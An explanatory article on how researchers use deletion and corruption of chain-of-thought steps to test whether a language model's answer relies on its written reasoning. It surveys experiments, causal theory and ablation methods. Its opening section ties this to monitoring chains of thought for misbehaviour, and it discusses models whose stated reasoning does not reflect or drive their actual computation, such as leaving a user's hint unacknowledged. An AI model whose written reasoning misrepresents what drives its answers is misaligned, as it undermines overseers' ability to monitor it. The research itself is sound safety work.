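# Corruption and ablation as tests of whether a language model relies on its reasoning

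## What the two tests are and where they came from

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It often does better on questions that take some working out if it writes the working before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called this working a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. They got the large models of the time to write chains of thought by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. Current reasoning models need no examples, because their developers train them to reason at length before they answer.

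Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on a step in its chain of thought, usually a sentence or an equation, by changing the step and measuring the effect on the answer. Deletion, which many papers call ablation, removes the step's content. Corruption replaces it, usually with something false. The deletion effect or corruption effect is the resulting fall in accuracy or in the probability of the original answer.

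Interest in these tests comes from people who want to learn about a model by reading its chain of thought. Wei and colleagues already hoped the chain would offer an "interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they granted that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, proposed a safety measure in which an automated monitor reads the chain and flags signs of intended misbehaviour. Such a monitor is of little use if the text has no bearing on what the model does. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, describe a hypothetical model that writes "Step 2: Grunkum" but computes its answer internally without using that line, which a reader could not detect from the text. This worry has grown as models have become better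 at answering without written reasoning, a trend that *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes as already casting doubt on the future of monitoring.

### Reliance, faithfulness and correctness

An answer relies on a reasoning step if, in the unaltered run, the answer causally depends on the step's content. Faithfulness is broader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Reliance is the part of faithfulness that editing the text can test. A model might rely on every line it writes and still omit something that influenced its answer, such as a hint from the user. It might also compute a sum internally, write it down and not use the written version, in which case the text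 describes the process well enough even though the answer does not rely on it. A lack of reliance is therefore evidence against faithfulness, but it is not conclusive.

Neither property is the same as correctness. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which the model LaMDA had reached the correct answer to a word problem, and found the logic and arithmetic sound in all but two. But a model can write sound reasoning and still get its answer another way, and it can also rely on faulty reasoning and reach a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging faithfulness by whether answers are correct, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. It is cleaner to compare the answer after the edit with the model's original answer, whether or not the original was correct. A fall in accuracy is an adequate substitute when most of the original answers were correct. Jacovi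 and Goldberg also argue for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict, because any explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up.

### One problem, two edits

*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, in a corruption experiment. In one GSM8K problem, Mark starts the day with 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times that many, and another friend then takes half of what he has. The task is to find how many buttons are left. A model might reason that 14 × 3 = 42, 42 + 14 = 56, and half of 56 is 28.

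Suppose a researcher wants to test the step that gives the total, 56. The halving step repeats that number, so the researcher has to cut the chain before it. The model then receives one of three versions.

| Version | Reasoning the model receives | Answer if it relies on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14 × 3 = 42; 42 + 14 = 56 | 28 |
| Total deleted | 14 × 3 = 42 | Nothing definite; 28 only by luck or by working out the total again |
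| Total corrupted | 14 × 3 = 42; 42 + 14 = 54 | 27 |

Corruption predicts a specific wrong answer here. Half of 54 is 27, a number that a model has little reason to produce unless it used the planted total. Giving the wrong answer that the error implies is follow-through, and GPT-4o mini did this in the experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal. Deletion predicts only that something will be missing. The model might halve the 42 and say 21, or it might guess.

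How the model is allowed to respond after the edit matters as much as the edit itself. The researcher can require a forced answer, in which the model must answer at once from the reasoning it has been given, or allow free continuation, in which it may go on reasoning first. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) force an answer from a reasoning model by keeping its reasoning up to some sentence, appending the marker that closes the reasoning, adding the opening words of an answer, and letting the model complete it.

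If the total is deleted, a forced answer requires the model to add 42 and 14 and halve the result without writing anything down. Under free continuation, the model can write "42 + 14 = 56" again and reach 28, so the same deletion may cause a wrong answer when the answer is forced but have no effect when the model continues freely. If the total is replaced with 54, the model only has to halve it to give a forced answer. Under free continuation, it can carry the 54 forward and answer 27, or correct the sum and answer 28.

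A model forced to answer before it finishes reasoning can be wrong for reasons other than the missing text. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave a model the first tenth of its own reasoning on a nested-function problem whose answer is 256. The model reached 256 all eight times it was allowed to continue freely, but when forced to answer immediately, it gave 4, an intermediate value in the calculation. A wrong forced answer alone is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the missing text.

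### The experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues had tried two similar experiments in 2022. In one, the worked examples in the prompt led the model to write a row of dots, as long as the equation it would have needed, before answering. In the other, the model gave its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as prompting without a chain of thought, which suggested that the words mattered and had to come before the answer. But these experiments changed what the prompt asked the model to write, rather than editing a chain it had already written.

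In August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight" as a research direction: have models think in text, and oversee the text. This plan requires a way to check that models rely on the text. The AI company Anthropic published such checks in two papers in July 2023. According to the papers' joint announcement, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, models sometimes ignore their reasoning, depending on the task and the size of the model.

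Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked mainly with a model of 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human feedback to be a helpful assistant. They gave it eight multiple-choice tasks, sampled 100 chains of thought for each question and split every chain into sentences. The chains were short, four sentences on average. The team then intervened in four ways:

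- Truncation, which they called early answering. They cut the chain after each sentence in turn, starting from an empty chain, and asked for an answer at once.
- Added mistakes. A second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error. The original model then wrote the rest of the chain afresh from that point and answered.
- Paraphrase. A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from there.
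- Filler replacement. Rows of ellipses took the place of the whole chain, at lengths from zero up to that of the longest chain sampled for the question.

Paraphrasing and filler replacement tested two other explanations of why a chain helps. If the useful information was hidden in the wording, rewording should have hurt accuracy, but it barely did. If the model only needed more tokens to compute over, ellipses should have helped, but they didn't improve accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on two.

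Lanham and colleagues used both truncation and added mistakes to test whether the model had settled on its answer before finishing its reasoning. For each test, they plotted how often the new answer matched the original answer against how much of the original chain came before the cut or the mistake. They then averaged the area above this curve across chain lengths, weighting each length by how common it was. The resulting score is 0 if the answer never changed and 0.5 if half the answers changed at every point.

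| Task | Truncation | Added mistakes | Accuracy without → with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 → 84 |
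| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 → 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

The two tests put the tasks in nearly the same order, and Lanham and colleagues read them as largely agreeing. But added mistakes gave a higher score than truncation on all eight tasks. The score was less than a fifth higher on AQuA and LogiQA, but at least twice as high on OpenBookQA and the tasks below it. Someone who ran only truncation on ARC Challenge would conclude that the model hardly used its reasoning, but would be noticeably less sure after running only added mistakes.

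The two procedures differed in two ways. Truncation removed text and then forced an answer, whereas the added-mistakes test falsified text and then let the model continue the chain freely. The whole gap therefore can't be attributed to the difference between removing text and falsifying it. Free continuation also introduces chance, since two chains sampled for the same question sometimes end in different answers even when neither contains a planted error. The added-mistakes score does not subtract the rate at which this happens.

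Multiple-choice questions make the results even harder to interpret. In the worked example from AQuA, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, which makes 7.2%. The planted error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the nearest option, though 7.2% is slightly nearer. The written reasoning followed the error exactly, but the score measured only whether the answer changed.

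The accuracy column shows why reliance has to be measured separately from accuracy. The chain of thought raised accuracy on LogiQA by about one percentage point, but the answers were more sensitive to edits there than on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy, but the answers depended on it more than they did on several tasks where it helped.

The results also depended on model size. Lanham and colleagues compared answers given with the full chain and with no chain at all, the extreme case of truncation. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore just be able to do the task without the chain. The team had no independent view of the model's internal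 reasoning, so they could not check any of the four tests against it. They offered each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

The companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), used both tests and called them truncation and corruption. It tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions from four tasks, comparing ordinary chain of thought with two formats that break the question into subquestions. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. For truncation, the model was again forced to answer from reasoning that had been cut short. For corruption, the model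 put a mistake into one step and then regenerated everything after it. This was done separately for three randomly chosen steps in each chain.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation sensitivity (area above the curve) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption sensitivity (% of answers changed) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

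The rows use different units, so figures can only be compared within a row. Moving from an ordinary chain to chain-of-thought decomposition barely changed truncation sensitivity but tripled corruption sensitivity. How much the subquestion format appears to increase the model's reliance on its reasoning therefore depends heavily on the test. The corruption figures are probably too low, if anything, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that only a little over two-thirds of the corrupted chains contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer.

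Another experiment in the same paper favored the ordinary chain. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with an ordinary chain and by 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition, and the team never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion. The user therefore had more unacknowledged influence under decomposition, the format that had looked much better under corruption. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the measures on a common scale and averaged them, which ranked chain-of-thought decomposition above the ordinary chain. They did not say which measure mattered more, and the average does not explain why truncation and corruption gave conflicting results.

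Both models have long been superseded, and their scores don't show how current models would perform. Reasoning chains have also grown longer. Lanham and colleagues edited one sentence out of about four, while Wang and Zhu report that chains from Qwen3-32B in thinking mode average 2,878 tokens on competition mathematics. Removing one sentence from a chain that long takes away a much smaller share of the reasoning. The procedures are still in use. Datta and colleagues model their forced answers on those of Lanham and colleagues, and apply them after every sentence of a modern reasoning model's chain.

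## Deciding which question the test should answer

Deleting a step shows whether the model needs it, while corrupting a step shows whether the altered content would affect the answer. The two tests can give opposite results for the same step, and both results can be correct. For example, a model may easily work out a missing number but copy a false one, or it may catch a false number but fail when the number is missing. Researchers therefore have to decide what they want to find out before choosing an edit.

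### Necessity, sufficiency and follow-through

People who study the inside of neural networks face a similar choice when they look for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the two usual criteria. A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades performance, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own.

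Both criteria also apply to written reasoning. In the button problem, the step that gives the total, 56, is necessary if the model no longer reaches the answer, 28, without it. The step is sufficient if the model reaches 28 from the question and that step alone. The sufficiency test is informative only if the model fails without any reasoning, since otherwise any step would pass.

Follow-through, as when a planted total of 54 leads the model to answer 27, is a third property.

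A step can have one of these properties and lack the others. If the chain states the total twice, neither copy is necessary, though either may be sufficient. If the answer combines two intermediate results, each may be necessary but not sufficient on its own. The total may also show follow-through without being necessary, if the model halves whatever total it finds but can add 42 and 14 again when the total is missing.

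The word "necessity" needs care when it is used for both circuits and written reasoning. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how circuit researchers test necessity by "noising", which replaces a component's value in a normal run with its value from a run on an altered prompt. Restoring the normal value in the altered run, called "denoising", tests sufficiency. Noising therefore often supplies wrong information instead of removing information. For written reasoning, it is clearer to use "necessity" only for tests that remove content and to report the effect of false content separately.

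Which property matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to shorten chains to save money needs to know which steps are unnecessary. So does someone who wants to know whether a model could do a dangerous task without writing anything down. Follow-through is more useful to someone who reads the chain to learn what is driving an answer, because it shows whether different text would have led to a different answer.

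### A cause compared with what?

Philosophers have argued that this kind of disagreement is built into causal claims. In *Causal Contextualism* (2012), Jonathan Schaffer discusses a train switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Setting the switch to local causes the passengers to arrive if the alternative is broken, but if the alternative is express, it affects only how quickly they arrive.

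Schaffer concludes that a causal claim has four places, in the form "c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*". Roughly, the claim is true if e\* would have happened had c\* happened. He had already defended this form in *Contrastive Causation* (2005).

The total in the button problem works like the switch. Suppose the model adds 42 and 14 again if the total is missing, but halves 54 if the total has been changed to 54. Then, in the same run, writing 56 rather than 54 caused the model to answer 28 rather than 27, but writing 56 rather than nothing made no difference to the answer.

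The alternatives to the effect matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists versions of the theory that attach an alternative only to the cause, or only to the effect. A deletion experiment usually supports a claim with an alternative only for the cause, because any change of answer counts. Follow-through requires an alternative for both, here 54 in place of 56 for the cause and 27 in place of 28 for the effect. A corruption experiment that only counts changed answers discards the information needed to tell whether the model used the planted number or was confused by the edit.

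Montminy and Russo (2015) reject Schaffer's view in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*. They hold that causation relates just two events, whatever comparison a speaker has in mind. On their account, c causes e if at least one relevant alteration of c would have led to something significantly different from e. Removing the cause completely or reducing it by any amount always counts as a relevant alteration. If an assassin puts 10 milligrams of poison in someone's coffee, the relevant alterations include putting in 9 milligrams, 8 milligrams or none.

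On this account, a positive result from either edit would be enough to call the step a cause of the answer. On Schaffer's account, the two results support separate claims. The disagreement affects experiments less than one might expect, because on both accounts a null result applies only to the alternative the researcher tried. So if corrupting the step changes the answer but deleting it doesn't, the null result from deletion does not cancel the positive result from corruption.

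Montminy and Russo add that relevance depends partly on norms, including what is statistically normal. If they are right, planting a total of 54, a slip the model might make, is a better test than planting a total of 9,000.

### Missing information and misleading information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) precisely defines the difference between removing and falsifying a component inside a network. To ablate a component, a researcher runs the network on an input x but replaces the component's value with another value a. Li and Janson measure the harm as the average distance between the altered network's outputs and its original outputs, which they call the ablation loss gap.

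Any replacement can do harm in two ways. Deletion here means removing information about x that later computation needed. Spoofing means inserting misleading information. The network may then treat x as a different input, or it may receive a mixture of signals that no training input produced and become incoherent.

They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and two labels, and depends entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If the component's information is removed, a sensible classifier should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, under their measure of distance. If the component instead carries the other input's value, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. The component did the same job in both cases, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the choice of replacement.

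A total ablation is one in which the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, so it reveals nothing about x. Three common methods qualify:

- zero ablation, which sets the value to zero;
- mean ablation, which uses the component's average value over many inputs;
- resample ablation, which uses its value on another input drawn at random.

All three replacements remove everything the component conveyed about x, so any difference between their effects must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the least harmful replacement, the constant a\* that gives the smallest average loss over all inputs. They call this replacement optimal ablation.

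They prove that no total ablation can have a smaller effect than this constant. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its average loss is an average of the losses from fixed constants, so it can't be smaller than the loss from a\*, the constant with the smallest loss. Any effect that another total ablation method measures beyond that of optimal ablation is therefore spoofing.

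The bound may still include some spoofing. If a component normally carries strong, exact information, there may be no value that conveys "unknown", so even the best constant would mislead the model a little. The harm from missing information alone could therefore be smaller than the bound.

Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation accounted for 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. Most of the effect measured by the older methods therefore came from the harm done by the replacement rather than the loss of the component. These percentages come from an old model and concern components rather than sentences, so they can't be used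 to correct a result about a reasoning chain.

A comparison with a fourth method, counterfactual ablation, is useful for thinking about planted errors. This method takes the replacement from a matching prompt with different names. Li and Janson class it as a partial ablation because the replacement depends on the original input, so it may leave some useful information in place. In this comparison, the optimal constant accounted for 88.9% of the effect in the median component. A replacement that fits its surroundings seems to do much less additional harm than an arbitrary one.

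A planted error in a chain of thought is also a partial ablation. "42 + 14 = 54" is false, but it still shows that the next operation is addition, which numbers to add, and roughly how big the result should be. Deleting the line removes all of that. Corruption is therefore not necessarily the harsher test, because the corrupted chain contains more useful information than the shortened one, even though it also contains something false.

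Whether spoofing spoils an experiment depends on the experiment's purpose. Li and Janson want to know how well a network could have done without a component, and spoofing distorts that measurement. A corruption test, however, is meant to detect one effect of spoofing, which is that the model uses the planted information. A model that answers 27 has treated the problem as one in which the total was 54. Incoherence caused by conflicting information still distorts the result, and an answer of 31, which the planted total does not imply, would point to it.

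Another limitation is that ablation may activate mechanisms that the network had not been using. Li and Janson acknowledge this for optimal ablation but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. The limitation matters more for text than for components, because a language model working through a word problem needs no special spare mechanism to add 42 and 14 when the total is missing, even if it read 56 off the page in the unaltered run. A small deletion effect therefore shows that the model could do without the step, but the original answer may still have relied on it.

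### Does the choice of replacement still matter?

In circuit research, the choice of ablation method often changes the result. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested a well-known 26-head circuit for the "Mary and John" task by keeping the circuit and replacing everything outside it. A score of 1 means the circuit favours the correct name as strongly, on average, as the full model does. The circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resampling.

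Zhang and colleagues also looked at prompts on which the full model chose the wrong name. The circuit reproduced 15.2% of these errors under mean ablation, 10.0% under optimal ablation and 40.6% under resampling. Resampling therefore gave the circuit its best result on errors, although it had given the worst average score. This shows that the least harmful replacement isn't necessarily right for every purpose. It doesn't make resampling the better method, because choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half the errors.

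*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an even sharper change. Its standard test takes replacement values from an altered prompt. Under mean ablation, accuracy on one of its tasks, completing Python documentation, fell to zero for circuits in two models, while a circuit in a third still scored 0.92. The paper therefore compares its circuits' sizes only under a single replacement rule.

Other results depend less on the ablation method. Li and Subramani measured the damage from removing circuits in five models on six tasks, both by setting components to zero and by setting them to their mean values. For circuits made of whole components, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97, and the main conclusions held. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they had found the circuit. They also removed random sets of components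 of the same size and type, and counted only the damage beyond what those removals caused. For a reasoning chain, the corresponding control would be to delete an unrelated step of similar length.

The choice of what else to remove can matter more than the choice of replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deals with backup heads, components that take over when others fail. Ranking components by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups poorly, scoring between 0.603 and 0.753 across four kinds of replacement, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by the effect of ablating each one after another component had been removed scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the same four. Redundant text poses the same problem, since a researcher who deletes one of two copies will learn little about either.

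The safest practice is to report an effect together with the edit that produced it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for attention heads. It tests the same sets of heads under removal and under two directions of patching, without treating the three results as measurements of one true effect.

### A toy calculation

A small calculation shows how far apart the two tests can be when both work properly. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a model always answers correctly when its reasoning is intact, and always takes the total from the text. The edits then have the following consequences:

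- After deletion, the model recomputes the missing total with probability r₀. Otherwise it answers wrongly.
- After corruption, it notices the planted error with probability d. If it notices, it recomputes the correct total with probability r₁, and otherwise answers wrongly.
- If it doesn't notice, it adopts the error and gives the wrong answer that the error implies.

Accuracy after deletion is r₀, so the deletion effect is 1 − r₀. After corruption, the model is right only if it both notices the error and recomputes the total, so its accuracy is d·r₁ and the corruption effect is 1 − d·r₁. Follow-through occurs in a fraction 1 − d of runs.

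| How the model behaves | r₀ | d | r₁ | Deletion effect | Corruption effect | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills gaps, misses most errors | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Often fails to fill gaps, catches most errors | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.145 | 0.10 |
| Fills gaps, catches most errors | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Rarely fills gaps, misses most errors | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

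By assumption, the model relies on the written total in every row. Yet the deletion effect ranges from 0.03 to 0.90 and the corruption effect from 0.07 to 0.94, because the model handles each kind of damage better in some rows than in others.

If the model recomputes equally well in both situations (r₀ = r₁ = r), the corruption effect exceeds the deletion effect by r(1 − d), which is never negative. The gap is widest for a model that is good at arithmetic but bad at checking. This may be one reason why added mistakes changed more answers than truncation did in Lanham and colleagues' experiments.

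For deletion to have the larger effect, d·r₁ must be greater than r₀, so the model must be better at replacing a total it has detected as wrong than at supplying a missing one. This is plausible when the planted error leaves the sum visible and the deletion removes it. Given "42 + 14 = 54", the model only has to redo the addition, but if the text stops at 42, it must first work out that an addition is needed.

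A model that can't recompute gains little from noticing errors. If the model in the last row caught 90% of planted errors instead of 30%, its corruption effect would still be 0.82.

These probabilities also depend on the experiment: r₀ and r₁ will tend to be higher under free continuation than with a forced answer.

The model may not always use the written total. Suppose it does so in a share u of runs, and in the others reaches the answer by some route that neither edit disturbs. Both effects are then multiplied by u. With u = 0.1, r₀ = 0.70, d = 0.30 and r₁ = 0.97, the deletion effect is 0.03 and the corruption effect is 0.07. After rounding, these match the effects for the model that fills gaps and catches most errors, so we can't tell from two small effects whether a model used the written total in every run, as that one did, or in only a tenth of them.

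### What each pair of results could mean

An actual experiment measures the two effects but not the probabilities behind them, so every pair of results has more than one explanation. In the table below, "small" means no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the unedited chain. Several explanations can be true at once, and the tests in the last column work best when the researcher changes one thing at a time.

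| Deletion effect | Corruption effect | Possible explanation | Further test, and the result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The model uses the value when it is there and recomputes it when it is missing | Force an answer, or also delete the numbers needed for recomputation: the deletion effect rises |
| Small | Large | False text misleads the model wherever it appears | Plant an error in a statement that the answer does not need: the answer still changes |
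| Large | Small | The model notices the error and repairs it | Read the continuation for a correction, and plant an error that is harder to notice: the corruption effect rises |
| Large | Small | Deletion removed more than the value, such as the operation or the space to compute | Remove only the value, or use filler of the same length: the deletion effect falls |
| Large | Small | The planted error does not imply a different answer | Work out the implied answer and plant an error that does change it: the corruption effect rises |
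| Small | Small | The answer does not rely on the step | Edit every copy of the value and the numbers behind it, then force an answer: both effects stay small |
| Small | Small | Another copy supplies the same information | Edit all the copies together: at least one effect rises |
| Small | Small | The model recomputes missing values and repairs false ones | Force an answer and plant an error that is harder to notice: both effects rise |
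| Large | Large | The answer relies on the step's content | Plant several different values: the answer follows each one |
| Large | Large | Any edit at this point disrupts the model | Reword the step without changing its meaning: the answer still changes |

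## Deleting a step: the ways to do it and what each removes

After "42 + 14 = 56" is deleted from the button problem, the model may still get the number 56 by reading it in a later sentence, writing it again, or working it out internally. Deletion methods differ mainly in which of these routes they leave open. The table lists the methods roughly from least to most thorough.

| Method | What stays behind | Can the model detect the gap? | Access needed |
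|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting one sentence | All other text, including restatements | No mark, but the reasoning may jump | A way to give the model an edited chain |
| Truncation | Everything before the step | No mark, but the chain stops early | The same |
| Filler replacement | Length and position, and all text outside the replaced part | Yes | The same |
| Blocking attention | All the text in its original position, including restatements | No mark in the text, but the internal signals are unusual | The model's weights, and code that changes how it runs |
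| Resampling until the content stays away | The question and the text before the step | No, because the model writes the new text itself | A way to continue an unfinished chain, many times over |
| Unlearning | Whatever else the model knows | No | The weights, and the means to retrain them |

Every method except unlearning leaves the model's own knowledge intact.

### Cutting one sentence

The simplest deletion removes one sentence and joins the text on either side. It needs no access to the model's internals, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models through their APIs. But according to *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026), outsiders can't edit the full reasoning of many commercial models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt it. For those models, researchers have to test reasoning written in the visible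 reply instead.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) edited single steps in the mathematical reasoning of five open models. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced the model's internal signals for it with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of the four edits meaningfully affected whether the model reached the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. Because deleting a step gave the same result as paraphrasing it, a single deletion reveals little about a long chain of this kind.

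In their main experiment, they removed steps cumulatively. They first discarded any step that gave away the answer by itself, such as "So the answer is -21", and everything after the point at which the model could already answer. They then tried removing the remaining steps one after another, keeping a removal only if at least four of five forced answers were still correct and the shortened text was still reasonably probable for the model. With their best method of choosing which steps to try first, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and problem set. Most steps could therefore be removed together, but not all of them, which testing each removal separately could not have shown.

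Some researchers leave a mark where the step was. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested closed models on 100 medical exam questions by replacing one step at a time with "[REDACTED]" and running the model again. The mark keeps the text from reading as though nothing were missing, but it may also lead the model to try to fill the gap, which it might not do if the step were deleted without a mark.

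### Truncation

Truncation removes the step and everything after it, so no later restatement of it remains. But a changed answer could be due to any of the missing text. To isolate the effect of one sentence, a researcher can cut the chain just before it in one run and just after it in another, then compare the answers.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. They cut 20 chains of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences each, on hard mathematics problems and forced 100 answers at each cut. Sentences that carried out calculations changed these answers most. When the model could instead continue freely from each cut, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the largest effects.

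One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was at first heading for 20, which is wrong because it counts a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal, and from there it usually reached the right answer, 19. Forcing an answer did not reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model had announced the conversion but not yet done it. Truncation with a forced answer therefore tends to rate steps that contain results as more important than steps that lead to them.

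### Filler replacement

Filler replacement removes a step's content but keeps its length. Lanham and colleagues had replaced the whole chain with filler, but Nikankin and colleagues replaced a single step with "Let me think..." and added dots until it had as many tokens as the original. The length matters because each token gives the model another round of computation, and deleting the step would remove that computation too. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) replaced everything after a given step with filler, which amounts to truncation with padding.

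Researchers disagree on whether replacing a step with filler counts as removal or corruption. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* describes replacing a step with "[REDACTED]" as removing it, and calls the experiment an ablation. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) refers to edits of the written chain in general, including those of Lanham and colleagues, as "contextual corruptions". This section groups filler with deletion because filler asserts nothing false. Unlike an empty space, though, a row of dots is strange text that may confuse a model, and it may also help one. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a test in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked steps, so researchers can no longer assume that filler's only effect is to remove content.

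### Blocking attention to the step

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on information from earlier tokens. A researcher with access to the weights can block attention to one sentence without changing the text, so the text's length and the position of every other sentence stay the same.

Bogdan and colleagues kept all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence, in every layer, and measured how far the model's predictions shifted in each later sentence. This maps which sentences draw directly on which others. But the later sentences were written while the blocked one was still available, so they can repeat what it said. If the blocked sentence worked out the number 56 and a later one reads "half of 56 is 28", the model can still get the 56 from the later sentence.

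A narrower block leaves even more routes for the blocked content to reach the answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and blocked attention from the answer position to the words of the question. Accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. The tokens in between could still attend to the question and relay its content, so the paper treats the result as a measure of how much the model reads the question directly, not of how much it uses the question overall. Likewise, blocking only the answer's attention to a reasoning step measures only direct reading of that step.

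Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore compared the results with those from resampling. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the difference is expected because resampling also picks up indirect effects and is noisy. Even so, a correlation this low means one method can't replace the other for judging a particular step.

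### Resampling until the content stays away

The methods so far leave the model with a text that it did not write. Resampling avoids this by letting the model write a replacement. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a version that also deals with content that comes back after its removal. It works as follows:

1. Let the model write a complete chain, and split it into sentences.
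2. Choose a sentence, remove it and everything after it, and have the model continue from there 100 times.
3. Use a second model that turns sentences into numerical vectors to measure how similar the new sentences are in meaning to the removed one.
4. Keep only the continuations in which no sentence, at that point or later, resembles the removed one.
5. Compare the outcomes of these continuations with the outcomes when the original sentence is present.

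The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of outcomes have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. Macar and colleagues call the result counterfactual++ importance:

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | content of S never appears) ‖ p(outcome | S is present) ]

*Thought Anchors* used an earlier measure, which required only that the sentence written immediately in place of S differ from it. Under that rule, a model could drop "42 + 14 = 56", write "Let me add these up", and state the total in the next sentence. The run would count as lacking the total, although the model had written the total before answering.

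Resilience measures how hard a sentence's content is to get rid of. After removing the sentence and resampling, the researcher looks for the sentence in the new text that most closely matches it. If the match is similar enough, the researcher resamples from that point, and repeats this until no close match appears or the process hits a preset limit. The score is the number of times the content came back. In the button problem, a score of 3 would mean that the model restated the total three times before producing a continuation without it.

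However, "similar enough" is a loose standard. The threshold is the median similarity between sentences, so about half of all pairs meet it. A sentence on the same subject may count as a return even if it does not repeat the content.

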